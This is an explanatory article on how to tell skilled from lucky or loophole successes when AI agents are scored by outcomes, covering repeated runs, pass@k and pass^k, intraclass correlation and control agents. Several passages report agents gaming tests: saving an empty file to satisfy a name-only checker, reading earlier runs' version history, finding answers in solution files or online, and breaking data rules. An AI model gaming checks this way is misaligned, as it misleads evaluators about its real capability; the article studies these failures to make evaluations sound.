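# Telling skilled success from lucky success when AI agents are scored by results

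## What a result can and cannot say about an agent's skill

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or filling in web forms, with little human help. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Developers, buyers and governments want to know how capable these agents are, so researchers set them tasks and count how many they complete. Most of these tests score only the final result, such as whether the repaired program works or the right booking is in the database. An agent therefore gets the same score whether it succeeded through competence, chance or a flaw in the test.

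### The parts of a test

The environment is whatever the agent acts on: a file store, a website, a game, a simulated shop. A run is one complete attempt at one task. During a run the scaffold passes the model all the text so far, the model produces a response that usually contains an action, and the environment returns a result. The scaffold adds both to the text and goes round again, until the agent stops or hits a limit. The full record of a run is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as

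τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening instructions, G_k is the model's k-th response, R_k is the environment's reply to it, and ⊕ means joining end to end. Each response depends on everything to its left, so a small early difference can send two runs of the same agent down different paths. In their own tests of coding agents, runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

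A checker, usually a short program but sometimes another language model acting as judge, turns the end state of a run into a score. An outcome score is one that the checker computes from the end state alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between record and end state with a booking agent. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of its trajectory, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

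Chance enters a run in several places. A language model normally draws each next piece of text at random from the likely candidates, and a simulated environment may draw its customers, prices or cards. A seed is a number that makes some of these draws, but seldom all of them, come out the same in every run that uses it. (Researchers also loosely call one of several repeated runs a seed.) Bjarnason and colleagues set their models' temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next piece of text. They then ran DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, ten times on the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The share it solved still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. The remaining variation comes from rounding in the arithmetic, the way servers group requests, and the environment. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the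 same problem in commercial model services.

### Skill as an average, luck as a gap

If the same agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, its skill has to be some kind of average. Let Y be the result of one run on task x, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers measure add-ons for agents, writes μ(x) for the expected value of Y over all the runs the agent might have made at that task. Averaging μ(x) over a stated range of tasks gives a single number S, the agent's skill over that range. Luck is the gap between one result and that expectation, Y − S. It has two parts:

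Y − S = [Y − μ(x)] + [μ(x) − S]

The left bracket is the luck of the run and the right bracket is the luck of the task. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time in tidy file stores and 35% of the time in messy ones, and the range holds equal numbers of both, so S is 0.65. A pass in a tidy store beats that expectation by 0.35, of which 0.30 comes from drawing an easy store. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in *Amstat News* for members of the American Statistical Association, describes this arrangement in statistical terms: "our process is the prediction, and luck is the residual". One run is a poor guide to S because Y can only be 0 or 1. Zhang calls a single run an unbiased but very imprecise estimate.

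Both quantities change with the range, so a claim about skill means little unless the person making it states the range. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes the two ranges that testers most often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not detectably in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy carries the extra uncertainty of which questions the test's builders happened to pick. The range of random draws matters too. If a tester could freeze every draw, the agent would either always pass or always fail, and a lucky pass would count as perfect skill.

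### Four ways to find a file

In an invented task, an agent must find the signed lease for the Hamburg warehouse in a company's file store and save a copy in an answer folder as lease.pdf. The store holds four files that look right: two drafts, an expired lease and the signed one. The four runs below all earn an outcome score of 1.

In one run, the agent searches for the warehouse's address, opens all four files, compares their dates and signature pages, and copies the signed lease. In a second, it opens nothing and picks one of the four files at random, which happens to be the right one. In a third, it copies whichever file is at the top of the list. That is always the signed lease, because the test's builder uploaded it last and the store sorts by newest first. In the fourth, the checker tests only whether the answer folder contains a file called lease.pdf, and the agent saves an empty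 file under that name.

The competent search is a skilled success: the agent would usually repeat it, by the means that the test was meant to measure. The random pick is a lucky success, because it depended on a favourable draw and would often not recur. Copying the top file and saving an empty one are loophole successes. They come from a flaw in the environment or the checker, and they can recur every time without any of the intended skill. With made-up but plausible rates, the four behave like this:

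| What the agent does | Kind of success | Passes in 100 runs | Passes after someone shuffles the list | Passes once the checker reads the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and compares the files | Skilled | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Picks one of four at random | Lucky | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Copies the top file | Loophole in the environment | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Saves an empty file as lease.pdf | Loophole in the checker | 100 | 100 | 0 |

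A tester can quickly rule out guessing by repeating the test. Suppose the tester starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent searches competently or picks at random. A competent searcher is 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 times as likely to pass as a guesser, so one pass raises the probability of competence from 50% to 79%, and three passes in a row raise it to 98%. But an agent that copies the top file passes every time, compared with 95% of the time for the searcher, so each further pass makes copying slightly more likely relative to competent searching. A perfect record over a thousand runs would therefore be better evidence of a flaw in the test than of careful reading.

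Repeated runs expose a guess only if the agent guesses afresh each time. A model that always prefers the file with "final" in its name will pass every run if the signed lease happens to be that file. Because this luck comes from the task, the tester has to vary the task to detect it.

Psychologists encountered recurring false success long before there were AI agents to test. Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century, correctly answered arithmetic problems. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. More exhibitions of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the horse would have kept answering correctly.

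Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) name the two kinds of loophole in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A test has task validity if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The store that lists the right file first breaks this condition, even though the checker works correctly and the agent delivers the lease. A test has outcome validity if a positive score indicates success at the task. The checker that looks only at file names breaks this second condition. Both failures occur in practice. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair.

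A change to the test can expose a loophole if it leaves the intended skill as useful as before, as shuffling the list does. Luo and Peng (2026) used this principle in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*. They gave 135 short-answer questions based on Wikipedia to three open models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) under three conditions: with only the permitted sources, with an extra source containing the correct answer, and with an otherwise identical extra source containing a wrong answer. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one, so a good part of the score depended on the planted answer. The comparison does not separate how much the correct answer helped from how much the wrong one hurt. Planting the correct answer also obscured a real difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller by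 5.0 points with permitted sources only, but scored 0.6 points lower when both had access to the correct answer.

Experiments like this have a cost that repetition does not. Someone has to suspect the loophole first.

### Good processes with bad results

So far every run has ended in a pass. Amstat News crosses the quality of a decision with the quality of its result and gives each combination a name, two of them familiar from the poker table. Filled in with the file store, it looks like this:

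| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | Deserved win: the agent compares the files and copies the signed lease | Bad beat: the agent compares the files, but the store goes offline before the copy finishes |
| **Unsound process** | Dumb luck: the agent picks at random and hits the signed lease | Just deserts: the agent picks at random and copies a draft |

The column calls dumb luck, a good result from an unsound process, the most damaging combination because it gets rewarded before anyone notices the flawed process. Loophole successes also combine an unsound process with a good result, but they have little to do with luck. It is also not always obvious which processes are unsound. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that finds the cause of a software fault and fixes it with one that reaches a working repair by trial and error. Both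 get the label "resolved". But some users would call trial and error a skill if it works nearly every time and the agent tests each attempt.

Bad luck can mislead anyone comparing agents on few runs. The competent searcher fails in 5 runs out of 100, and a tester who sees one of those failures and a random picker's success will rank the two the wrong way round. More runs fix this problem, but they don't fix a test that fails good work every time, which is the opposite of the loophole. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. Among other faults, the checker rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the model scored 95% after repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold.

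People have trouble judging the quality of a decision separately from its outcome once they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation with an 8% death rate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician had the same facts in both versions. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

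Baron and Hershey accept that results can still be evidence. If the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, a good result is a reasonable hint that the decision was better informed than it looks. This applies only partly to agents, because the tester can see everything the agent saw during the run by reading the trajectory. But the trajectory does not show what the model learned in training, so a pick that looks like a wild guess may rest on that knowledge.

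### Why testers score end states at all

Checking an end state is fast and inexpensive, and two people running the same checker will usually get the same answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want testers to read trajectories as well, but they grant in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that outcome scoring is "simple, scalable, and appears objective". *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, recommends it for its low cost and because it ignores how elegant the approach was. Anthropic adds that agents regularly find valid methods that a test's designers did not foresee, and a checker that required particular steps would mark those methods wrong. An end-state checker can also mark valid solutions wrong if its designers listed too few acceptable end states. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the customer-service benchmark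 τ²-bench because it found a gap in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the one in the answer key.

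## Running the same agent many times

An agent that passes a task once may not pass it again, and the direct way to find out is to rerun it. With enough runs, a tester can estimate μ(x), the agent's chance of success at task x, and measure how much a benchmark score varies by chance alone. The statistics are elementary, but some kinds of luck remain in the score no matter how many times the agent runs.

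### Noise from the runs and noise from the tasks

Suppose a benchmark has M tasks, an agent attempts each of them N times, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of this score into two parts. In the notation of the previous section their result is

Var(score) = Var[μ(x)] / M + E[μ(x)(1 − μ(x))] / (M × N)

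The term with Var[μ(x)] comes from the choice of tasks. If the test's builders had drawn M other tasks from the same range, some would have been easier for this agent and some harder. The other term is run-to-run noise. In it, μ(x)(1 − μ(x)) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result when the agent passes with probability μ(x), and E averages this variance over the tasks. Only this term contains N, so more runs push it towards zero but don't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the range that the tester cares about. If the builders picked an unrepresentative set, more runs won't correct it.

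Two hypothetical agents show how much the split can vary. A coin-flipping agent solves each of 500 tasks half the time. If it attempts each task once, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, all of it run-to-run noise. An all-or-nothing agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, so it scores exactly 50% on every run and has no run-to-run noise. Its score still depends on how many solvable tasks the builders happened to include, and for 500 random tasks that uncertainty is also 2.2 points. The totals match because, with pass/fail results and one attempt per task, the two terms always add up to S(1 − S)/M, where S is the agent's average success rate over the range. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the total uncertainty in the score, but repeated runs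 are needed to measure how much of it comes from run-to-run noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the noise from the answers prediction noise and the noise from the questions data noise, and shows that comparing two models is easier than measuring one, provided both attempt the same tasks. Similar models tend to struggle with the same questions, so much of the data noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 points to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, with one answer per problem and no pairing of the results. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, as does averaging many answers per problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many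 benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise once the results are paired. This is a good argument for repeats, because they can remove prediction noise.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for error bars understate the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, an agent passes a single task five times out of five. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, but an agent with a success rate of only 55% would pass all five about one time in twenty.

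### pass@k and pass^k

Whether inconsistency matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test each attempt and throw away the failures needs only one good attempt out of several, but an airline that lets an agent issue refunds needs every attempt to be right. The first case is measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second by pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The two are equal when k = 1. Researchers introduced pass@k for models that write code and pass^k for customer-service agents.

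To estimate them, a tester makes N runs of a task, with N at least as large as k, and counts the passes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a,

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. The fractions simply count subsets. If an agent passes 6 runs out of 10, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. In 4 of these all three runs fail, and in 20 all three pass, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. A tempting shortcut is to cube the observed pass rate, which gives 21.6%. On average the shortcut comes out too high, because overestimates of the pass rate grow more under cubing than underestimates shrink.

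The two invented agents have the same pass@1 and differ in everything else:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Run-to-run standard error, 500 tasks once each | Standard error from the choice of 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping: solves every task half the time | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 2.2 points | 0 |
| All-or-nothing: always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2.2 points |

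The coin-flipping agent and the all-or-nothing agent tie on a leaderboard that reports pass@1, even though the coin-flipping agent passes only by luck and the all-or-nothing agent would pass the same tasks again.

A high pass@k is weak evidence of skill on its own. The agent that picks one of four files at random when asked for the Hamburg lease has a pass@5 of 76%, but a pass^5 of 0.1%. A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if somebody can recognise the good attempt. Retries are valuable when a checker can do this easily, as with many programming tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long office tasks in real business software, with partial credit for steps completed. For four models, keeping the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by roughly 8 points over a single attempt. But the benchmark's checker picked the best attempt,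 and an office would need something equivalent.

### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. They tested each combination at the temperature the model's developer recommends and again at temperature 0, which made twelve configurations. Ten runs of each configuration over the 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls. The table shows each configuration's mean score over the ten runs and the standard deviation between runs.

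| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

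Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation is a steadier measure than this range, which tends to grow with more runs. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. The spread was larger there in four of the six rows and the same in the other two. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for reproducibility may therefore be measuring a weaker agent, and still needs to repeat the runs.

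When DeepSWE-preview ran the same task twice in nano-agent, the two runs typically first differed at the fifth token (a short piece of text, often a word) at the recommended temperature, and at the 56th at temperature 0. Runs that first differ by one word can end with different results, as happened with one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0. The task was to make a page-handling class in the web framework Django work with Python's ordinary loops. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The run that wrote "search" looked inside a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other run looked through the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

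DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%, so there are clearly some tasks it can do and others it cannot. But fewer than half of its passes came from tasks it solved in all five runs. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, scoring 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures. The largest gain from retries was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

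The standard deviations support a similar conclusion. If every task were decided by a coin flip weighted to match these pass rates, the run-to-run standard deviation on 500 tasks would be a little over 2 points. The observed figure for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym is 1.5 points, so run-to-run noise makes up about half of the total variance of a single-run score. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share is about a quarter. These shares are rough because ten runs give only an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation.

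From the spread between runs one can work out how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of Δ points when scores vary with standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

runs of the whole benchmark. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a difference that is really there. At the median spread of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a 5-point difference needs 2 runs per agent, a 2-point difference needs 9, and a 1-point difference needs 36. Thirty-six runs of SWE-bench Verified are 18,000 attempts for each agent. Many published comparisons use one run each, and at this spread two single runs of the *same* agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

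The calculation covers only run-to-run noise, so it applies to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, not to generalized accuracy. This noise must shrink as scores approach 100%. At 95% on 500 tasks, for example, the run-to-run standard error can't exceed about 1 percentage point. The three models here date from 2025 and scored well below 95%.

### Intraclass correlation

Psychologists and medical researchers have long summarised the split between the two kinds of noise in one number, the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

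ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

The coin-flipping agent has an ICC of 0 and the all-or-nothing agent an ICC of 1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (October 2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues estimated the ICC on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant questions at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES has 824 questions whose answers draw on several documents, and they used a random sample of 50 questions. Most agents attempted every question 64 times, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

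| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Variance between questions | ICC | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.629 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.735 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.496 | 0.089 |

On GAIA level 3, the variance between GPT-5's runs was about twice that of GPT-4o (last column), even though GPT-5 had the higher ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues take the higher ICC as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable, but the variance between runs suggests otherwise. GPT-4o failed nearly every question on nearly every run, which left little room for variation. GPT-5's ICC is higher because it reliably solved some questions and reliably failed others, so its variance between questions was eight times GPT-4o's. An ICC measures how well a single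 run separates the questions an agent can do from those it can't, so comparing two agents' ICCs is a poor way to judge which is steadier.

For the same reason, their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves seems too strict. GPT-5's ICC on FRAMES was lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was almost 14 points higher. With 64 runs of each of the 50 questions, run-to-run noise in GPT-5's accuracy is only about half a point. The larger uncertainty comes from having only 50 questions. The 95% interval for GPT-5's accuracy runs from 68.9% to 85.8%, despite 3,200 runs, because it allows for other questions the sample might have contained.

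Their advice on spending a fixed budget is sounder. If a tester has a budget of 400 runs and tasks differ a lot in difficulty, running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a much more precise score than running 10 tasks 40 times each. In their example, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, the standard error is 68% lower. More repeats are the better choice once the tester has used every available task, or when the aim is to learn which tasks the agent does reliably. With only a few repeats, though, the ICC estimate can be too high. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, it was 0.428 after two runs per question and 0.304 after 64, because with two runs some of the luck in each run is still counted as a difference between questions. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

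*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which attempted each of 87 tasks five times. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. These counts show the inconsistency more plainly than the ICC of 0.78, which sounds reassuring. A benchmark that recorded only one run per task would have counted both reliable and occasional successes, with no way to distinguish them.

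### When the runs share their luck

The formulas so far treat repeats of a task as independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Repeats made on the same afternoon may not be. They use the same model service and the same network, and if the service is slow that day, several of them may time out together. The results then vary more than coin-tossing allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. A common way to model it, the beta-binomial distribution, lets the success probability itself vary from batch to batch. If r is the correlation between two runs in the same batch, the variance of the pass rate over N runs of a task is

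[μ(x)(1 − μ(x)) / N] × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Even when the correlation between runs, r, is only 0.1, ten runs carry about as much information as five independent ones, and adding more runs to the batch can never provide more information than ten independent runs would.

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted this model to results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It fitted both much better than an ordinary coin-toss model did. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but the usual error bars were much too narrow, which matters most for agents close together in the ranking. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known security flaws, reports the same pattern.

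A better fit can have causes other than temporary conditions that affected all the runs. Both studies predict each result from one number for the agent's ability and one for the task's difficulty. An agent that knows a particular code library very well will beat that prediction on every run of a task that uses it, and the model will count this as overdispersion too. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to spread the runs over different days and servers. Results in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* hint that this is worth doing. In one campaign, the Sonnet model's score varied between repeats on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. In a separate campaign with the same settings, on 50 of those tasks, it varied on 23 (46.0%). At the first campaign's rate, a random 50 would be expected to include about 13 such tasks.

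Other luck is shared by design. A simulated shop draws its customers at random, and if the tester fixes the seed, every run meets the same customers. Let V_env be the variance of the agent's expected result from one draw of the environment to another, and V_agent the variance between runs within the same draw. With J draws of the environment and N runs in each,

Var(average result) = V_env / J + V_agent / (J × N)

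Suppose an agent's profit from an invented shop varies with a standard deviation of $300 between draws of customers and $400 between runs with the same customers. If a tester makes 100 runs with one set of customers, the average profit has a standard error of $40. But that average is uncertain by about $303 as an estimate of what the agent would earn from customers in general, because all 100 runs had the same customers, who may have been unusually good or bad. Drawing new customers for each of the 100 runs would reduce the uncertainty to $50.

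Fixing the environment is still the right choice for some purposes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 19 tasks with ten simulated tools that always return the same response to the same request, so any difference between runs comes from the model. Shi and colleagues restore their business software to the same starting state before every run, so that earlier runs don't affect later ones and every agent starts from the same position. Mustahsan and colleagues, by contrast, let their agents search the live web and counted any answer that took over two minutes as wrong. Their measure of the agent's inconsistency therefore includes the effects of slow websites, and perhaps of an inconsistent judge.

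A tester who wants both quantities can run every competing agent several times in each of several draws of the environment, using the same draws for all agents. This is often impractical when the environment is a piece of history, such as one football season or one year of share prices, and that is the main difficulty in testing betting and trading agents.

### Keeping the best run

A developer who runs a benchmark several times and publishes the highest score overstates the agent's performance, even if every run was honest. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of three runs averages 0.85σ above the true mean, the best of five 1.16σ and the best of ten 1.54σ. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the SWE-bench Verified runs, publishing the best of ten adds about 2.3 points. In R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% and scored 26.4% in its best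 run. A team that tries ten small variations of a scaffold that make no real difference and reports the best score inflates its result in much the same way.

Repeating the runs can reveal this sort of selection, because selected results tend to be worse when repeated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* compared a benchmark's recorded runs with fresh repeats of the same 50 tasks by several models. The repeats did worse on tasks where the benchmark had recorded a success and better where it had recorded a failure. These differences cancelled out, so the average over all tasks barely changed.

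Keeping the best of several attempts is reasonable when the aim is to get good work, as long as the score used to choose the attempt isn't also used to describe it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured the value of this policy in *Identical Runs, Different Results*.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

Their agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents could test their work on 100,000 flights from 2006, and the final score came from another million unseen flights from that year. In September 2026 the authors combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

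Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the six averages differed by at most 0.0095. Individual runs within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so the choice of pairing mattered less than chance variation between runs. A team comparing two scaffolds on the same model, with three runs of each, would have ranked the worse one higher in 28% to 44% of cases. The paper estimates that telling the scaffolds apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

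A further 156 runs with the larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than those with GLM-5.3 Flash. This difference is 7.1 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet if each model had been run only once, Flash would have scored higher 28% of the time. Averages over many runs can be very precise even when a single run of each agent is a poor guide to which is better.

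Picking the best result was much easier than ranking the agents. A simulated team made three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one that did best on the 100,000 practice flights. On the unseen flights, the median program chosen this way scored 0.0081 higher than the median single attempt, nearly as large a gain as switching to the bigger model. The rejection step is essential because ten of the 312 runs in the six pairings had broken the data rules, for instance by training on the practice flights, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study.

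The study also has an unusually clear case of luck that every run shared. When the finished programs from all nine pairings were scored on a million flights from 2007, the average gain of the rule-abiding programs over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Programs' scores on the practice flights had a rank correlation of about 0.99 within pairings with their scores on the unseen 2006 flights, but the correlation between 2006 and 2007 scores was only 0.38. About two thirds of the improvement was therefore specific to 2006. Hundreds of repeats had not revealed this because every run used flights from that year.

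This is one task with one dataset, and the authors say the sizes may differ elsewhere. They ran the models through commercial services whose software may have changed between runs. They count such changes as part of the variation, since any customer would face them too.

### Princeton's reliability measurements

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University ask whether agents are becoming steadier as they become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allows that setting.

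For each task they take the observed pass rate p over the five runs and compute

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and then average over tasks. The value is 1 if all five runs agree and falls towards 0 as the results approach an even split. It is one of twelve measures. Others compare the actions taken in different runs, inject faults into the tools, reword the instructions, or check whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

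Across two years of models, accuracy rose clearly but the combined reliability score rose only a little, and less on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

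An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. On the tracker, the least accurate agent passes 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost level with the four most accurate agents, which pass 75% to 80% of the time and score 0.81 to 0.87. The ten agents in between score 0.55 to 0.73. This is partly because an agent near either end of the accuracy scale has less room to vary. pass^k avoids the problem because it counts only reliable success. Five runs are also few for measuring outcome consistency. An agent that flips a coin on every task would still get 0.2 on average, because five results can't divide evenly between passes and failures. Figures from early versions of the paper are not comparable with current ones, because the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. It was corrected after several readers noticed the problem.

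Another of their tests shows a limit of plain repetition. They had each instruction reworded in five ways that kept its meaning, and many models' results changed noticeably, even though the same models handled faulty tools well. Someone who repeats a task five times in the same words won't see this effect, because the wording, lucky or unlucky, is the same in every run.

### Successes that repeat for the wrong reason

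Repeated runs do not reveal that an agent succeeded through a loophole, as section 1 showed. The agent that saves an empty file called lease.pdf has a pass^5 of 100%, perfect outcome consistency and no run-to-run noise. If a loophole works on only some of a benchmark's tasks, it can even raise the ICC by making those tasks look easy and the rest hard.

While preparing the final version of its reliability results, the Princeton group audited its own GAIA scaffold and found three ways for an agent to get the right answers without working them out. The file that held each question also held its solution, and the agent had access to the folder. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name. And in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer will be right on all five runs, so it will score well on both accuracy and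 consistency. The group found these routes by inspecting the scaffold and what the agents did in it, and has since closed them.

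## Control agents and audits of the benchmark

Repeating a run can't reveal a loophole, so testers also run control agents, which they know to be unskilled. A control agent does nothing, acts at random or follows a fixed script, and the usual checker scores it. Any points it earns don't require skill, so another agent has to beat its score before anyone can claim that agent is skilled. Most control agents are cheap to run because they don't call a language model.

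*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through psychology experiments, uses as a control a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. It ran the script ten times on each of ten tasks and scored the hundred sessions with the same code that scores real agents. Random key-pressing had passed four of the benchmark's tests too easily, so *CogArena* tightened two, replaced one and dropped the other. After these changes, the script still scored 0.184 on the part of the benchmark that tests for statistically significant patterns of behaviour, because random responses sometimes produce such patterns by chance.

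How informative a floor is depends on the control agent used to set it. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of memory in robots, chance contributes nothing to the success rate. That rules out passing by accident, but it doesn't show that the tasks need memory, since a robot that handles objects well and remembers nothing might still pass some of them. Where a task amounts to choosing one of k objects, such a robot would be expected to score 1/k. Over 140 such episodes, it would average 35.3 successes. The model compared with this floor had 33, which is no evidence that it remembered anything.

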